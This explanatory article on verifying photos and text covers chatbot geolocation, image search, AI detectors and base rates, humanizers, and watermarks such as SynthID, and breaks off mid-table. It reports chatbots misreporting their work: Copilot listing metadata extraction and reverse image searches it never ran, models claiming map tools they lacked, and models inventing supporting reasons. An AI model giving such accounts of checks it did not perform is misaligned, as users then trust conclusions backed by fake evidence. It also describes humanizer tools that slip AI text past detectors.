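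Image search can still do better than a chatbot when the web has many similar pictures. Russell (2026), in *Be careful about using image search*, tried a few of his own photographs of Yale University in February 2026. Google Lens correctly identified a college dining hall. Gemini placed the same photograph in the Great Hall of Hart House in Toronto and added details about the coats of arms in its stained glass. Russell tried too few pictures to establish an error rate, but this example shows that a wrong answer can be very specific.

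Foeke Postma, who has run Bellingcat's tests since 2025, told CJR that he uses chatbots to interpret details he might not catch himself, such as vegetation, building styles or a sign in an unfamiliar language. Digital literacy specialist Mike Caulfield called a chatbot's reasoning "very often just a first draft", useful because it may supply a place or a clue to verify.

This works because a location is much easier to check than to find. If a chatbot names a street for the flood photograph, the reader can open street-level pictures of it and see whether the balconies and shopfronts match. She doesn't need to know how the chatbot found the street or whether its reasoning was sound. Caulfield warns that people without expertise can't tell when a chatbot is making things up. That is a serious problem when they have only the chatbot's reasoning to go on, but it matters less when they can compare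 the photograph with pictures of the street.

### The Tow Center's ten photographs

Even exact coordinates don't show when a photograph was taken or whether a camera took it. In 2025, the Tow Center tested seven chatbots: Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT. It gave them all the same ten news photographs by professional photojournalists and asked whether each picture was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. All ten had appeared in reputable publications, so a fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly by following links from an image search.

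Across 280 queries, 14 answers (5%) gave the correct location, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, getting all three right just over a quarter of the time, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a real image search and gave correct links to pages with the picture. Perplexity's paid search got only the Valencia photograph completely right. The chatbots were best at identifying locations and worst at identifying photographers. The modes that research or "think" for longer produced more answers, but not necessarily more correct ones.

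The 5% figure comes from a stricter test than the reader needs. She wants to know whether the picture shows this flood, and a chatbot that got the place and date right would have told her, even if it named the wrong photographer. The result is worse for the chatbots when compared with ordinary image search, which handles these photographs well.

Every chatbot also called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated. o4-mini-high did so most often, for six of the ten. Sometimes a chatbot judged a downloaded copy of a photograph to be AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photograph to be real, or the reverse. Both files showed the same scene, so at least one of the verdicts must have depended on something else.

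Since all ten photographs were real, the test could measure only one kind of mistake. Chatbots also make the opposite mistake of accepting fake pictures as real. In a report by the news agency AFP, carried by RNZ (2025), Gemini and Copilot both said a picture made with Google's Gemini was a genuine picture of a protest. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones are much better at locating photographs, but Full Fact still found chatbots accepting fakes in its 2026 trial.

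### Checks that never happened

One of Copilot's answers in the Tow Center's test looked far more thorough than the rest, but it placed a photograph of the aftermath of an earthquake in Myanmar at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. It named John Smith as the photographer and 23 June 2025 as the date. According to the answer, Copilot had extracted the file's metadata, run image searches on Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, used a Bellingcat tool that works out locations from shadows, and searched the records of the US Copyright Office.

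Copilot had done none of these checks. The file was a screenshot and had no such metadata. Most people would notice that Saint Basil's Cathedral is the wrong answer for an earthquake in Myanmar, but if Copilot had guessed a town in Thailand, the same list of checks would have made the guess more convincing.

A language model can write "I ran a reverse image search" whether or not it ran one, because it generates that sentence the same way it generates any other text. A user who treats the sentence as evidence relies on the chatbot's word twice, once for its conclusion and again for how it reached it. If the chatbot links to a page with the same photograph, she can open the page and check. If it lists several checks but links to none of them, she should treat its answer as if it had listed no checks.

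The problem persists. 澎湃新闻 reports that models in its November 2026 test claimed afterwards to have used map tools they may not have had full access to. ChatGPT acknowledged that it had not really used Google Earth to match the terrain in three dimensions. That is probably true, but it is only the model's own account of what it did.

Chatbots can invent reasons as well as checks. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with GeoGuessr, an online game in which players work out where a street-level picture was taken. Three top players, including the reigning world champion, wrote 800 explanations of how they had located 500 scenes. The researchers then asked AI models to locate the same scenes and explain their answers, and scored how closely each model's reasons matched the players'.

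| Who gave the reasons | Correct country | Match with expert reasons (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert players | 90–97% | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 44 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 58% | 24 |
| A model that knew the place but never saw the picture | – | 18 |

The experts scored only 57 against one another because they often picked out different features, so a low score doesn't mean that the reasons are false. The last row is worrying because a model given the country and city, but no picture, wrote reasons that scored almost as well as those of a small model given the picture. An AI judge assigned the scores, which correlated only moderately with human grading (0.69), so small differences between models mean little.

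James Hays, one of the researchers, finds it suspicious that the features models invent so often fit the correct country. In Georgia Tech's article on the work, he suggests that the models recognise the place first and then look for supporting evidence, fabricating some of it. If he is right, a long list of reasons adds little to the guess itself. Individual reasons can still be useful. If a chatbot cites a yellow number plate, anyone can check the photograph for one.

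### AI summaries on top of image search

Image search has become harder to inspect. Google now sometimes puts an AI-written summary above the matches in Lens. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) reports the results of uploading stills from misleading videos that the charity had already debunked. For at least ten of the clips, the summary failed to identify the footage as inauthentic or made false claims about what it showed.

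In four cases the summary repeated the claim that had circulated with the clip. A video of a crowd on a beach, apparently in Goa, India, had been shared as footage of asylum seekers arriving in Dover, and the summary described people "gathered on Dover Beach". Another summary identified a plane taking off from Heathrow in May 2024 as the Air India flight that crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025.

Other errors seemed to come from the model alone. Full Fact uploaded two frames, moments apart, from a clip of the military video game Arma 3. One summary described a weapon that shoots down incoming projectiles, and the other described a SpaceX rocket launch. The investigation doesn't give an error rate, because Full Fact chose clips that had already fooled people and did not report how many it tried.

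Google said it had reproduced some of the errors and blamed the search results, which included web pages and social media posts that combined the matching picture with false information. The summary drew on these pages and posts. Full Fact replied, in effect, that the summaries were spreading falsehoods whatever the cause. Google's explanation is plausible, at least for the four repeated claims. If it is right, the summary is not an independent check, because the more widely people share a picture with a false caption, the more pages with that caption an image search will find. Readers would do better to skip the summary and look for the oldest page in the results.

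Since then, Google has combined the two methods further. *Ask a Techspert* (McHugh-Johnson, 2026), an interview on the company's blog, explains how AI Mode handles a picture. Gemini uses the picture and the user's question to select tools, and can run several Lens searches at once. It then combines the results into a single answer with links. A chatbot that runs an actual image search avoids the mix-up between the two kitchens if it shows the user the match. But when Hunter gave AI Mode a photograph, it confidently gave the wrong location. Lens put the exact matches on a separate tab from the results that opened first.

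Searching the web helps AI models judge footage, but much more with some fakes than with others. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, made 222 misleading videos and kept only those that fooled Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 without web search. They then let nine models search for related videos and compare. GPT-5.5 identified 88% of the false points when the videos placed real footage in a false context, but between 11% and 17%, depending on the type, when they contained AI-made faces, objects or scenes. A common mistake was to find related footage and explain the AI-made part as ordinary editing. Every video in the test was misleading, so the results don't show how often the models would flag one that wasn't.

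## AI detectors for text and images

An AI detector examines only the file itself, so unlike an image search, it doesn't need an earlier copy of the picture. If the reader uploads her flood photograph, the detector may return "97% likely AI". That score doesn't measure the chance that AI made the picture, although most people would read it that way.

### How a detector is trained

Most detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into groups. Developers collect many real photographs or human-written texts, and many AI-made ones. The program gives each item a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts its internal settings until the AI-made items tend to score high and the others low. The developers don't specify which patterns the program should use, so it may rely on real traces of a generator or on an incidental difference between the two collections,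 such as sharpness or formal vocabulary.

Some text detectors also use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, on the theory that AI text is more predictable than human writing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial text detectors, describes GPTZero as a tool of this kind. Pangram is a trained classifier, and its developers repeatedly retrain it on human texts that are hard for it to classify. This is meant to reduce false positives, in which a detector labels human-made or authentic material as AI-made.

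Detectors do worse on material unlike their training examples. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 16 freely available image detectors on 2.6 million images, with fakes from 291 generators. The best detector was 75.0% accurate and the worst 37.5%, and accuracy depended a lot on how well a detector's training data matched the test images. Companies keep releasing new generators, so a detector that worked well last year may not have been trained on the fakes in circulation now.

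### What the score means

A detector gives each item a score and labels it "AI" if the score reaches a threshold, such as 0.5. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives, but the detector misses more AI-made items.

AI detectors often give scores from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.97 doesn't necessarily mean a 97% chance that the item is AI-made. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran four text detectors on human passages and AI imitations of them. A free detector based on an older language model, RoBERTa, gave scores of 0.9 or more to at least 95% of the AI passages but also to 90% of the human ones, so a score that high was almost no evidence that a passage was AI-written. With Pangram, the threshold that best separated human from AI text was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels, so even a good detector's scores can mean different things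 for different kinds of writing.

Developers can calibrate a detector so that 97% of the test items scoring 0.97 are AI-made, but that figure holds only for the mix of items in the test. Suppose half the test items were AI-made. If a reader's picture comes from a source where one picture in ten is AI-made, a score of 0.97 means a 78% chance that the picture is AI-made. If one in a hundred is AI-made, the chance is 25%. The detector can't adjust for the source because it receives only the file.

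### Why most alarms can be false

To work out how often a detector's alarm is right, the reader needs its false-positive rate, its detection rate (the share of AI-made items that it labels as AI-made) and the base rate (the share of all checked items that are AI-made).

Suppose a detector catches 80% of fakes and flags 13% of real images. The table shows what happens when someone runs 1,000 images through it:

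| | 100 of the images are fake | 500 of the images are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 80 | 400 |
| Real images flagged | 117 | 65 |
| All alarms | 197 | 465 |
| Alarms that are right | 41% | 86% |
| Fakes among the images not flagged | 20 of 803 (2.5%) | 100 of 535 (19%) |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the first, most alarms are false because there are nine real images for every fake, so the 13% of real images it flags outnumber the 80% of fakes it catches. Bayes' rule gives the same result. An alarm is about 6.2 times as likely for a fake as for a real image, which is useful evidence, but when the odds start at 1 to 9, a flagged image is still more likely to be real.

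When fakes are rare, reducing false positives raises the share of alarms that are right much more than catching the remaining fakes does. If this detector caught all 100 fakes in the first column but still flagged 13% of real images, 46% of its alarms would be right. If it still caught only 80 fakes but flagged 1% of real images, 90% of its alarms would be right.

Nobody knows the exact base rate for the reader's photograph, but she can estimate it roughly from where she found it. A picture credited to a news agency's photographer is much less likely to be AI-made than one from an anonymous account that posts pictures of a new disaster every day.

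Even a correct AI detector can show only whether a picture was made by AI, not whether the claim it accompanies is true. Correctly flagging the picture of the house in Nepal as AI-made, for example, would not establish whether the flood killed 212 people.

### Fifteen war photographs, edited two ways

The 13% in the example is realistic. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) describes NewsGuard's audit of five image detectors in April and May 2026. NewsGuard took 15 authentic images related to the Iran war from sources such as Reuters and the Associated Press, and used AI to make two altered versions of each, for a total of 45 images. It asked for better lighting and a blurred background in the first version, and a change of meaning, such as a missile hitting a ship, in the second. NewsGuard counted a score of 50% or more as a verdict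 of "AI".

The five tools flagged the real images 13.3% of the time. ScamAI flagged six of the 15 (40%), ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine flagged none. But Hive and Sightengine did worst on the heavily altered images, with Sightengine catching only five of the 15. ScamAI caught 12, ZeroGPT 14 and AI or Not all 15.

A person who looked only at false positives would have chosen Hive or Sightengine, and could then have accepted a fake image of a sinking ship as real. AI or Not had the best combined result on these two sets. Even at its error rates, if 100 of 1,000 images were fake, only about 62% of the images it flagged would be fake.

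With only 15 images in each set, these percentages are rough. A tool that flagged none of 15 real photographs could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 18%. The photographs may also have been unusually difficult. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can cause false positives, and that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features. That explanation is fair, but people most want to check pictures from wars and disasters.

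Detection companies also use the label "AI-generated" to mean different things. ScamAI applied it to 93% of the lightly edited images, AI or Not to 87% and ZeroGPT to 80%, compared with 27% for Hive and Sightengine. ScamAI's co-founder defended such verdicts on the grounds that even minor AI editing leaves a trace. Sightengine's founder said its basic model is meant to flag only images that AI has generated or heavily edited. AI had altered the lightly edited files, as ScamAI's co-founder argued, but someone who reads "AI-generated" will probably conclude that the event in the picture didn't happen, even if AI only brightened the image.

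That may partly explain why the tools so rarely all agreed. On 35 of the 45 images, at least one tool gave a different verdict from the rest. A user who tries several detectors can expect conflicting verdicts, and she can't settle the question by going with the majority, because the label "AI" doesn't mean the same thing in every tool and tools that agree may be making the same error.

### A detector score against a real video

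In March 2026, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died. On 15 March he posted a video of himself in a café, joking about the rumours and holding up his hands to show five fingers on each. Users on X replied with a screenshot in which Hive, an AI detector, rated the video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Blachez and colleagues recount that some presented this as proof that he had been killed.

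The video was genuine. Tuquero (2026) reports in the PolitiFact article *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* that the café posted its own pictures of the visit. PolitiFact also compared the video with footage of the café from September 2025 and found the same beams and shelves, a comparison anyone could make without knowing how a detector works.

*Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that three expert teams also analysed the video for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, using a range of detection tools. All three found it very likely authentic. Some tools had flagged odd pixels around the coffee cup, but the experts attributed these to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket, and the blurred background to a smartphone's portrait mode. NewsGuard thinks a filter or light edit caused the blur, and that the blur led Hive to its verdict. PolitiFact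 consulted two researchers at Northwestern University, who got mixed results, so even experts' tools didn't all agree.

The high Hive score didn't prove that the video was AI-generated, and even proof of that wouldn't have shown that Netanyahu was dead. The chance that the video was AI-generated also depends on how common such fakes are. Suppose one in 1,000 videos like this, posted by a head of government and set in a real café, were AI-generated. Even if a score of 96.9% were perfectly calibrated on an equal mix of real and fake videos, the chance that this one was AI-generated would be about 3%. Tal Hagin, an analyst who verifies AI-generated media, made a similar point to BOOM when he called for much stronger proof against an official government account than against a random TikTok video.

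A detector also got a related case right. According to the University at Buffalo's *Siwei Lyu's Lab Tools Help Debunk Fake Netanyahu Video*, BOOM ran a fabricated video of Netanyahu's death through the university's DeepFake-o-Meter, which found a high probability that both the pictures and the sound were synthetic. The footage also contained visible inconsistencies, so BOOM didn't have to rely on the score alone.

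### The New York Times test

The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* tested more than a dozen detectors and chatbots in early 2026, using more than 1,000 scans. Many tools recognised a simple fake, a picture of two people laughing made with ChatGPT, but ChatGPT itself did not. The tools did worse on an image of an imaginary seaside port, possibly because some companies train their detectors mainly on faces, to catch fraud. If so, an image of a flooded street with nobody in it would also be difficult.

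Overall, the tools did better on real images than on fakes, and most missed AI edits to real photographs. Most of the detectors judged an altered picture of a woman arrested in Minneapolis, posted by the White House, to be real. NewsGuard found nearly the opposite for three of its five tools, which caught most heavy edits but flagged some real photographs. The two tests used different pictures and partly different tools, and several companies told The New York Times that they would soon release major updates. A layperson can't safely assume that detectors generally err in the same direction.

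Few of the tools could analyse video, and those that could had mixed results. Of the seven that could check audio, Sensity and Resemble.ai did best, identifying AI-made voices and music even after heavy alteration. The article doesn't give each tool's error rates, so its results can't be used in a calculation like the one above.

### How well people do without a tool

Some of these detectors are poor, but judging an image by eye may be worse. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identified AI images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54%.

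Suppose people recognise real photographs as often as they recognise fakes, 54% of the time. Among 1,000 images with 100 fakes, they would suspect 54 fakes and 414 real photographs. Fewer than 12% of the images they suspected would be fake, only slightly better than the 10% expected from picking at random. In the detector example, 41% of the flagged images were fake.

Other experiments had similar results. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people distinguished AI-generated images from real ones with an average accuracy of 54%, though Pavão deliberately chose difficult images. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues) describes a Microsoft study with about 287,000 judgments, in which accuracy was 62%. Participants did best with portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes, which would include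 a picture of a flooded street.

People did better in an earlier experiment with more than 50,000 participants. Kellogg Insight reports that they correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real photographs. Better generators probably explain part of the decline since then, but the experiments used different images and participants, so the figures don't show a clear trend. Someone may still notice a clue such as a generator's logo, but a feeling that a picture looks real is now very weak evidence.

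### Text detectors and their error rates

Early text detectors earned a bad reputation. OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023 because of low accuracy. That month, Fortune (2023) reported that the writer Janelle Shane had put part of her own book through two detectors. One rated it very likely to be AI-written and the other moderately likely. When she had ChatGPT rewrite a passage in absurdly literary language, the tools classified the result as human-written.

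The best commercial detectors have improved a great deal. Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 pre-2020 human passages, ranging from product reviews to novels, and a matching set written by each of four AI models. The table shows the errors at a threshold of 0.5, and the last column gives the range across the four models.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
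| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa missed little because it flagged nearly everything. Originality.ai's 37.3% was for text by Claude Opus 4. Jabarian and Imas also tried a separate threshold for each detector and type of text, chosen to give the best results on these same passages. With those thresholds, Originality.ai missed less than 5% in every category, but an ordinary user doesn't know which threshold is best for the text in front of her.

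Short texts are harder to classify. On passages under 50 words, and with the tuned thresholds, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human texts as AI and GPTZero up to 3.3%, depending on the type of text. Excluding news, Pangram missed at most 6.7% of the AI passages from any one model and GPTZero at most 20%. On news, the highest miss rates were 22% for Pangram and 44% for GPTZero, but these seem to come from only nine passages per model. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the short texts. Many social media posts are under 50 words, so detector results on them deserve less weight.

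These results are from 2025, and companies have since replaced the detectors and AI models tested. Epoch AI's newer test used 495 human passages of about 500 words each, all written by well-known writers before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), 16 of them fiction. Epoch AI also had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 297 passages from simple prompts. Pangram missed none of these, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

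Research summarised by the University of Florida (2026) is less favourable. Patrick Traynor and his co-authors conclude that commercial text detectors are "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". Their conclusion is easier to understand given that the people producing the text may try to avoid detection.

### Text that someone has rewritten

Epoch AI tested a way to get past the detectors that anyone with a chatbot and a few writing samples could use. It showed each AI model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the resulting passages. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini.

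Companies also sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text so that detectors won't flag it. The results for Pangram and GPTZero vary enormously with the method:

| Test | How the AI text was produced | Missed by Pangram | Missed by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Simple prompt | 0% | 1% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Imitation of an author | 10% | 11% |
| Jabarian and Imas, 2025 | Humanizer (StealthGPT) | Few | About half or more |
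| Published abstracts, 2026 | Humanizer (Undetectable AI) | 97–99% | 96% |

The last row comes from *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each of 642 abstracts from published academic papers in three ways, then put the rewritten versions through the humanizer Undetectable AI. Pangram still flagged fewer than 4% of the results. In a 2025 study, Pangram had seemed largely resistant to humanizers, but that study tested only one. Resistance to one humanizer therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to another. The two studies used different humanizers, kinds of text and versions of Pangram, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the change.

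Free detectors also have trouble with rewritten text. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested five on human texts and AI-styled rewrites. Only one had more than an 80% chance of giving a random AI rewrite a higher score than a random human text, where guessing would give 50%. The paper also warns that a humanizer can change a number or drop a name while leaving the overall meaning almost intact. For example, it could change the death toll in a report of the flood while lowering the report's AI score.

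Karr and colleagues also tested the detectors on human writing that AI had revised. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After Gemini revised them without seeing the rest of each paper, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For revised abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. Karr and colleagues conclude that an honest writer who uses AI for editing runs a higher risk of punishment than someone who cheats and uses a humanizer.

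Those flags were right as evidence that AI had affected the wording, but they would have been wrong every time as evidence that AI had supplied the ideas. Gemini had rewritten the sentences, and its instructions were to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar.

### Writers whose first language isn't English

The best-known criticism of text detectors dates from 2023, when Stanford researchers found that the detectors often mistook essays by non-native English writers for AI text. A likely explanation was that people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) still opens with the Stanford test, which ran seven detectors on 91 essays.

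*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each paired with a version that a native speaker had edited. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Four detectors stayed below 1%, so detectors don't inevitably flag second-language writing as AI-generated.

A native speaker's edits lowered the false-positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% for MAGE, a trained classifier, but raised it from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a language model's word probabilities. A simple bias against non-native English doesn't explain this, because the edits should then have lowered both rates. The detectors react to style, but they don't all flag the same styles.

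This study included no manuscripts by native writers, so it can't measure the gap between native and non-native writers. It also left out the commercial tools that most people use, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI, and Karr and colleagues did test commercial tools, but none compared native with non-native writers. The low false-positive rates they found are encouraging, but don't establish that the best tools are free of the bias found in 2023. Writers who use AI to polish their English also face the separate risk that Karr and colleagues measured.

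### When a detector is good evidence

When independent tests show that a detector rarely flags human work, a flag can be strong evidence that AI produced a text or image. If a text detector flags 0.1% of human texts and 90% of AI texts, and 100 of 1,000 texts are AI-written, about 99% of its flags will be right. Even if only 10 are AI-written, about nine of its ten flags will be right. No layperson could judge recent AI images nearly as accurately by eye. For text, Jabarian and Imas cite research in which people who often use ChatGPT for writing recognised AI text accurately, but a reader can't consult such people about every post.

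These rates are plausible for Pangram on long, ordinary text. It flagged none of the human passages in the two evaluations, and NeurIPS, a large AI conference, cites audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, a university that checked 20,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about 20 of them. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the ghostwriter Sally McGraw says she lost a possible job because several detectors flagged a sample she had written herself. One case can't establish an error rate, but it is a reason not to treat agreement among several detectors as proof.

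A verdict of "human" is much weaker evidence when someone may have tried to avoid detection. If a humanizer has reduced the detection rate to 4%, the detector will pass 96% of AI texts and 99.9% of human ones, so a pass is almost no evidence that a person wrote the text. A flag would still be strong evidence of AI writing, because 4% is forty times the false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the user would rarely see one.

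The error rates also have to come from material like the item being checked. When Pangram flagged a surprising number of the position papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026, the organisers ran it on papers that a similar conference had accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Any flags on those papers would have been false positives. The audit of the pages that chatbots cite began with a similar test on human-written texts.

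A reader can check a detector on a small scale herself. If it flags a long post by someone whose older writing is online, she can run ten of that person's posts from before ChatGPT through it. If it flags several, she should disregard the first result. If it flags none, she has some reassurance, though a detector with a false-positive rate as high as 26% would still pass all ten about one time in twenty.

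## Watermarks and the chatbots that read them

A watermark reader has an easier task than an AI detector because it looks only for a signal that the generator deliberately added. Kohli (2026) announced on 7 October, in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, that anyone can now use SynthID Detector, Google's watermark reader, on its own website. Someone who doubts the flood photograph can upload it there without asking a chatbot.

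### How software adds and finds a mark

Suppose an image generator secretly splits a picture's million pixels at random into two halves, then brightens one half and darkens the other by one level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Nobody would see the change, but software that knows the split can compare the average brightness of the two halves. The difference will be about 2 in a watermarked picture and rarely more than 0.3 in an ordinary one, because a random split spreads light and dark pixels almost evenly between the halves.

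This simple pattern no longer lines up if somebody crops or resizes the picture, so SynthID uses two neural networks. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that adds the mark after the generator has finished the picture and a decoder that looks for it later. The decoder needs neither the unmarked original nor the user's prompt. The method works with any image generator, so other companies can adopt it. A stronger mark survives more editing but is easier to see, so the designers have to compromise.

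They also have to decide how strong a signal counts as a watermark. Gowal and colleagues tested a version for partner companies at a setting that wrongly finds a mark in 0.1% of unmarked pictures. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this version found 99.72% of marks under the harshest edits in the test, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. Google ran this test itself, and the figures don't necessarily apply to the public website.

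A text watermark changes the choice of words. Google DeepMind explains that SynthID slightly raises or lowers the probability of each possible next word where this won't harm the answer. In a simplified version, the software secretly favours half of all words at each step, and 60% of the words in a marked text are favoured ones. A marked text of 200 words would then contain 120 favoured words, a count that an unmarked text would reach by chance about 0.3% of the time. A marked text of 20 words would contain 12, which an unmarked text would reach 25% of the time.

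Short or factual texts are therefore hard to watermark. A sentence stating that the flood killed 212 people, for example, has very little room for a watermark. Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledges that the method is weaker when the facts leave little choice of words, and that a thorough rewrite or a translation can greatly weaken the mark.

### Signed records

Content Credentials are signed records of a file's history, in a format that an industry coalition called C2PA maintains. Each company that adds to a record signs its entry with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, but only the key's holder can make it. If somebody alters the file without updating the record, the two no longer match and the check fails.

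A valid signature shows which company vouched for the record and that nobody has tampered with it since. Credentials can also cover ordinary photographs, so unlike a SynthID check, they can give positive evidence that a picture came from a camera. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* warns that credentials don't establish whether a file is definitely AI-generated.

Gowal and colleagues note that people often strip provenance metadata from images by accident and that removing it on purpose is trivial. A screenshot, for example, copies the pixels but not the metadata. SynthID's mark is in the pixels, so it has a good chance of surviving a screenshot.

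### A found mark and a missing mark

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures are AI-made, and 40 of those come from generators that use SynthID. With the error rates from Google's test, the tool finds a mark in nearly all of the 40 and in about one of the 900 real pictures. About 98% of the pictures in which it finds a mark are therefore AI-made. About 60 of the remaining 959 or so are also AI-made, so the absence of a detected mark lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 10% to 6.3%.

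Nearly all of this weakness comes from generators that don't use the mark. If all 100 AI-made pictures had carried one, a missing mark would have left about a one in 3,000 chance that a picture was AI-made. But a forger can choose a generator without a watermark, or download a model and run it with the watermarking step removed. EBU (2026) reports that internet users have also built tools that supposedly remove SynthID marks. A missing mark is therefore weakest as evidence that a picture is real when its maker has the most reason to hide the use of AI.

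A detected watermark is strong evidence that a picture is AI-made, but its strength also depends on how many of the pictures checked are AI-made. If only 10 of the 1,000 pictures were AI-made and four of those carried a mark, about one in five detections would be wrong at the same false-positive rate.

A correctly detected watermark can also mislead, as some detectors' labels do. Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, points out that the result doesn't distinguish a file that AI made from one that AI only edited. A person who wanted to discredit a real photograph could make a harmless AI edit to it and then invite others to check it.

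The test still has a great advantage over an AI detector because it doesn't depend on how real a picture looks. AIhub's *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* (2025) explains that the tool only finds the mark and can't recognise AI content as such. Better generators will make fakes harder for people, chatbots and detectors to recognise, but they needn't make a watermark harder to find. A picture that fooled the first chatbot because it looked convincing is no more likely to get past a watermark check for that reason.

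### The senator in the hospital bed

In July 2026, a picture spread on Reddit and X that seemed to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, wrapped in tubes. The picture was plausible because McConnell had gone to hospital on 14 June and had hardly appeared in public since. *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (eWeek, 2026) reports that the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in the picture on 8 July and identified it as AI-generated. *Система детектора дипфейків Google використана для розвінчання містифікації Макконнелла* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the mark had survived screenshots on several platforms.

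This is close to the best case for a watermark. The picture was realistic, a real event made it believable, and the check did not require an earlier copy of it. The result did not establish how ill McConnell was, but it ruled out the picture as evidence.

In September, Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) also successfully used a SynthID mark, tracing a fake picture of the British home secretary to tools from another company, OpenAI.

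Marks don't always survive copying or cropping. In a small test for eWeek, OpenAI's tool recognised an original ChatGPT image but missed a screenshot of it. The EBU found that Google's tool missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. The EBU also cites a July Reuters analysis in which Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own AI images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal.

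### Which tool reads which mark

A layperson can interpret a blank result only if they know whose watermarks the tool can read. The table combines the EBU's comparison from summer 2026 with details of Google's new website from Simons (2026), *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*.

| Tool | Whose content it can identify | Files | Chatbot needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID.com | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow | Images, video, audio | No |
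| Gemini | Google (SynthID), plus files with Content Credentials | Images, video, audio | Yes |
| OpenAI's Verify page | OpenAI | Images, audio | No |
| Meta's checker | Meta, which uses its own watermark, Content Seal | Images, video, audio | No |
| TikTok's checker | TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance tools | Images, video | No |

A layperson can now check for most of these marks without a chatbot. SynthID.com requires a Google, Apple or OpenAI account and limits the number of checks per day. Google has also built a check into its Chrome browser, which Techlicious says users can run by right-clicking the picture.

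Gemini is a poor choice for a general check, because it can't read the SynthID marks of the other companies. Google's help page for Gemini also says that if the tool finds no mark, Google's AI didn't create or edit the picture. That is too strong, since the same page says that many alterations can make a mark undetectable. SynthID.com, Google's other tool, words a blank result more cautiously. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) uploaded an image made with Grok, which doesn't use SynthID. The website called it "unlikely" that the image came from a SynthID partner's AI, and added that another organisation's tool might have made it.

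### When the chatbot garbles the result

When someone asks Gemini about a watermark, Gemini has to send the file to the watermark reader, receive the result and put it into words. Gemini's answer can therefore be wrong even when the watermark reader's result is correct.

In *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk reports that Gemini gave contradictory answers about the same file while Lead Stories was investigating a video. Schenk then made test files whose origin he knew. He had Gemini generate a picture of a robot and turn it into a short video, and he photographed and filmed a fact-checker with a phone. In each of four separate chats, he uploaded two files, one after the other, and asked each time whether the file had a SynthID watermark.

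| First file | Second file | Gemini's answer about the second file |
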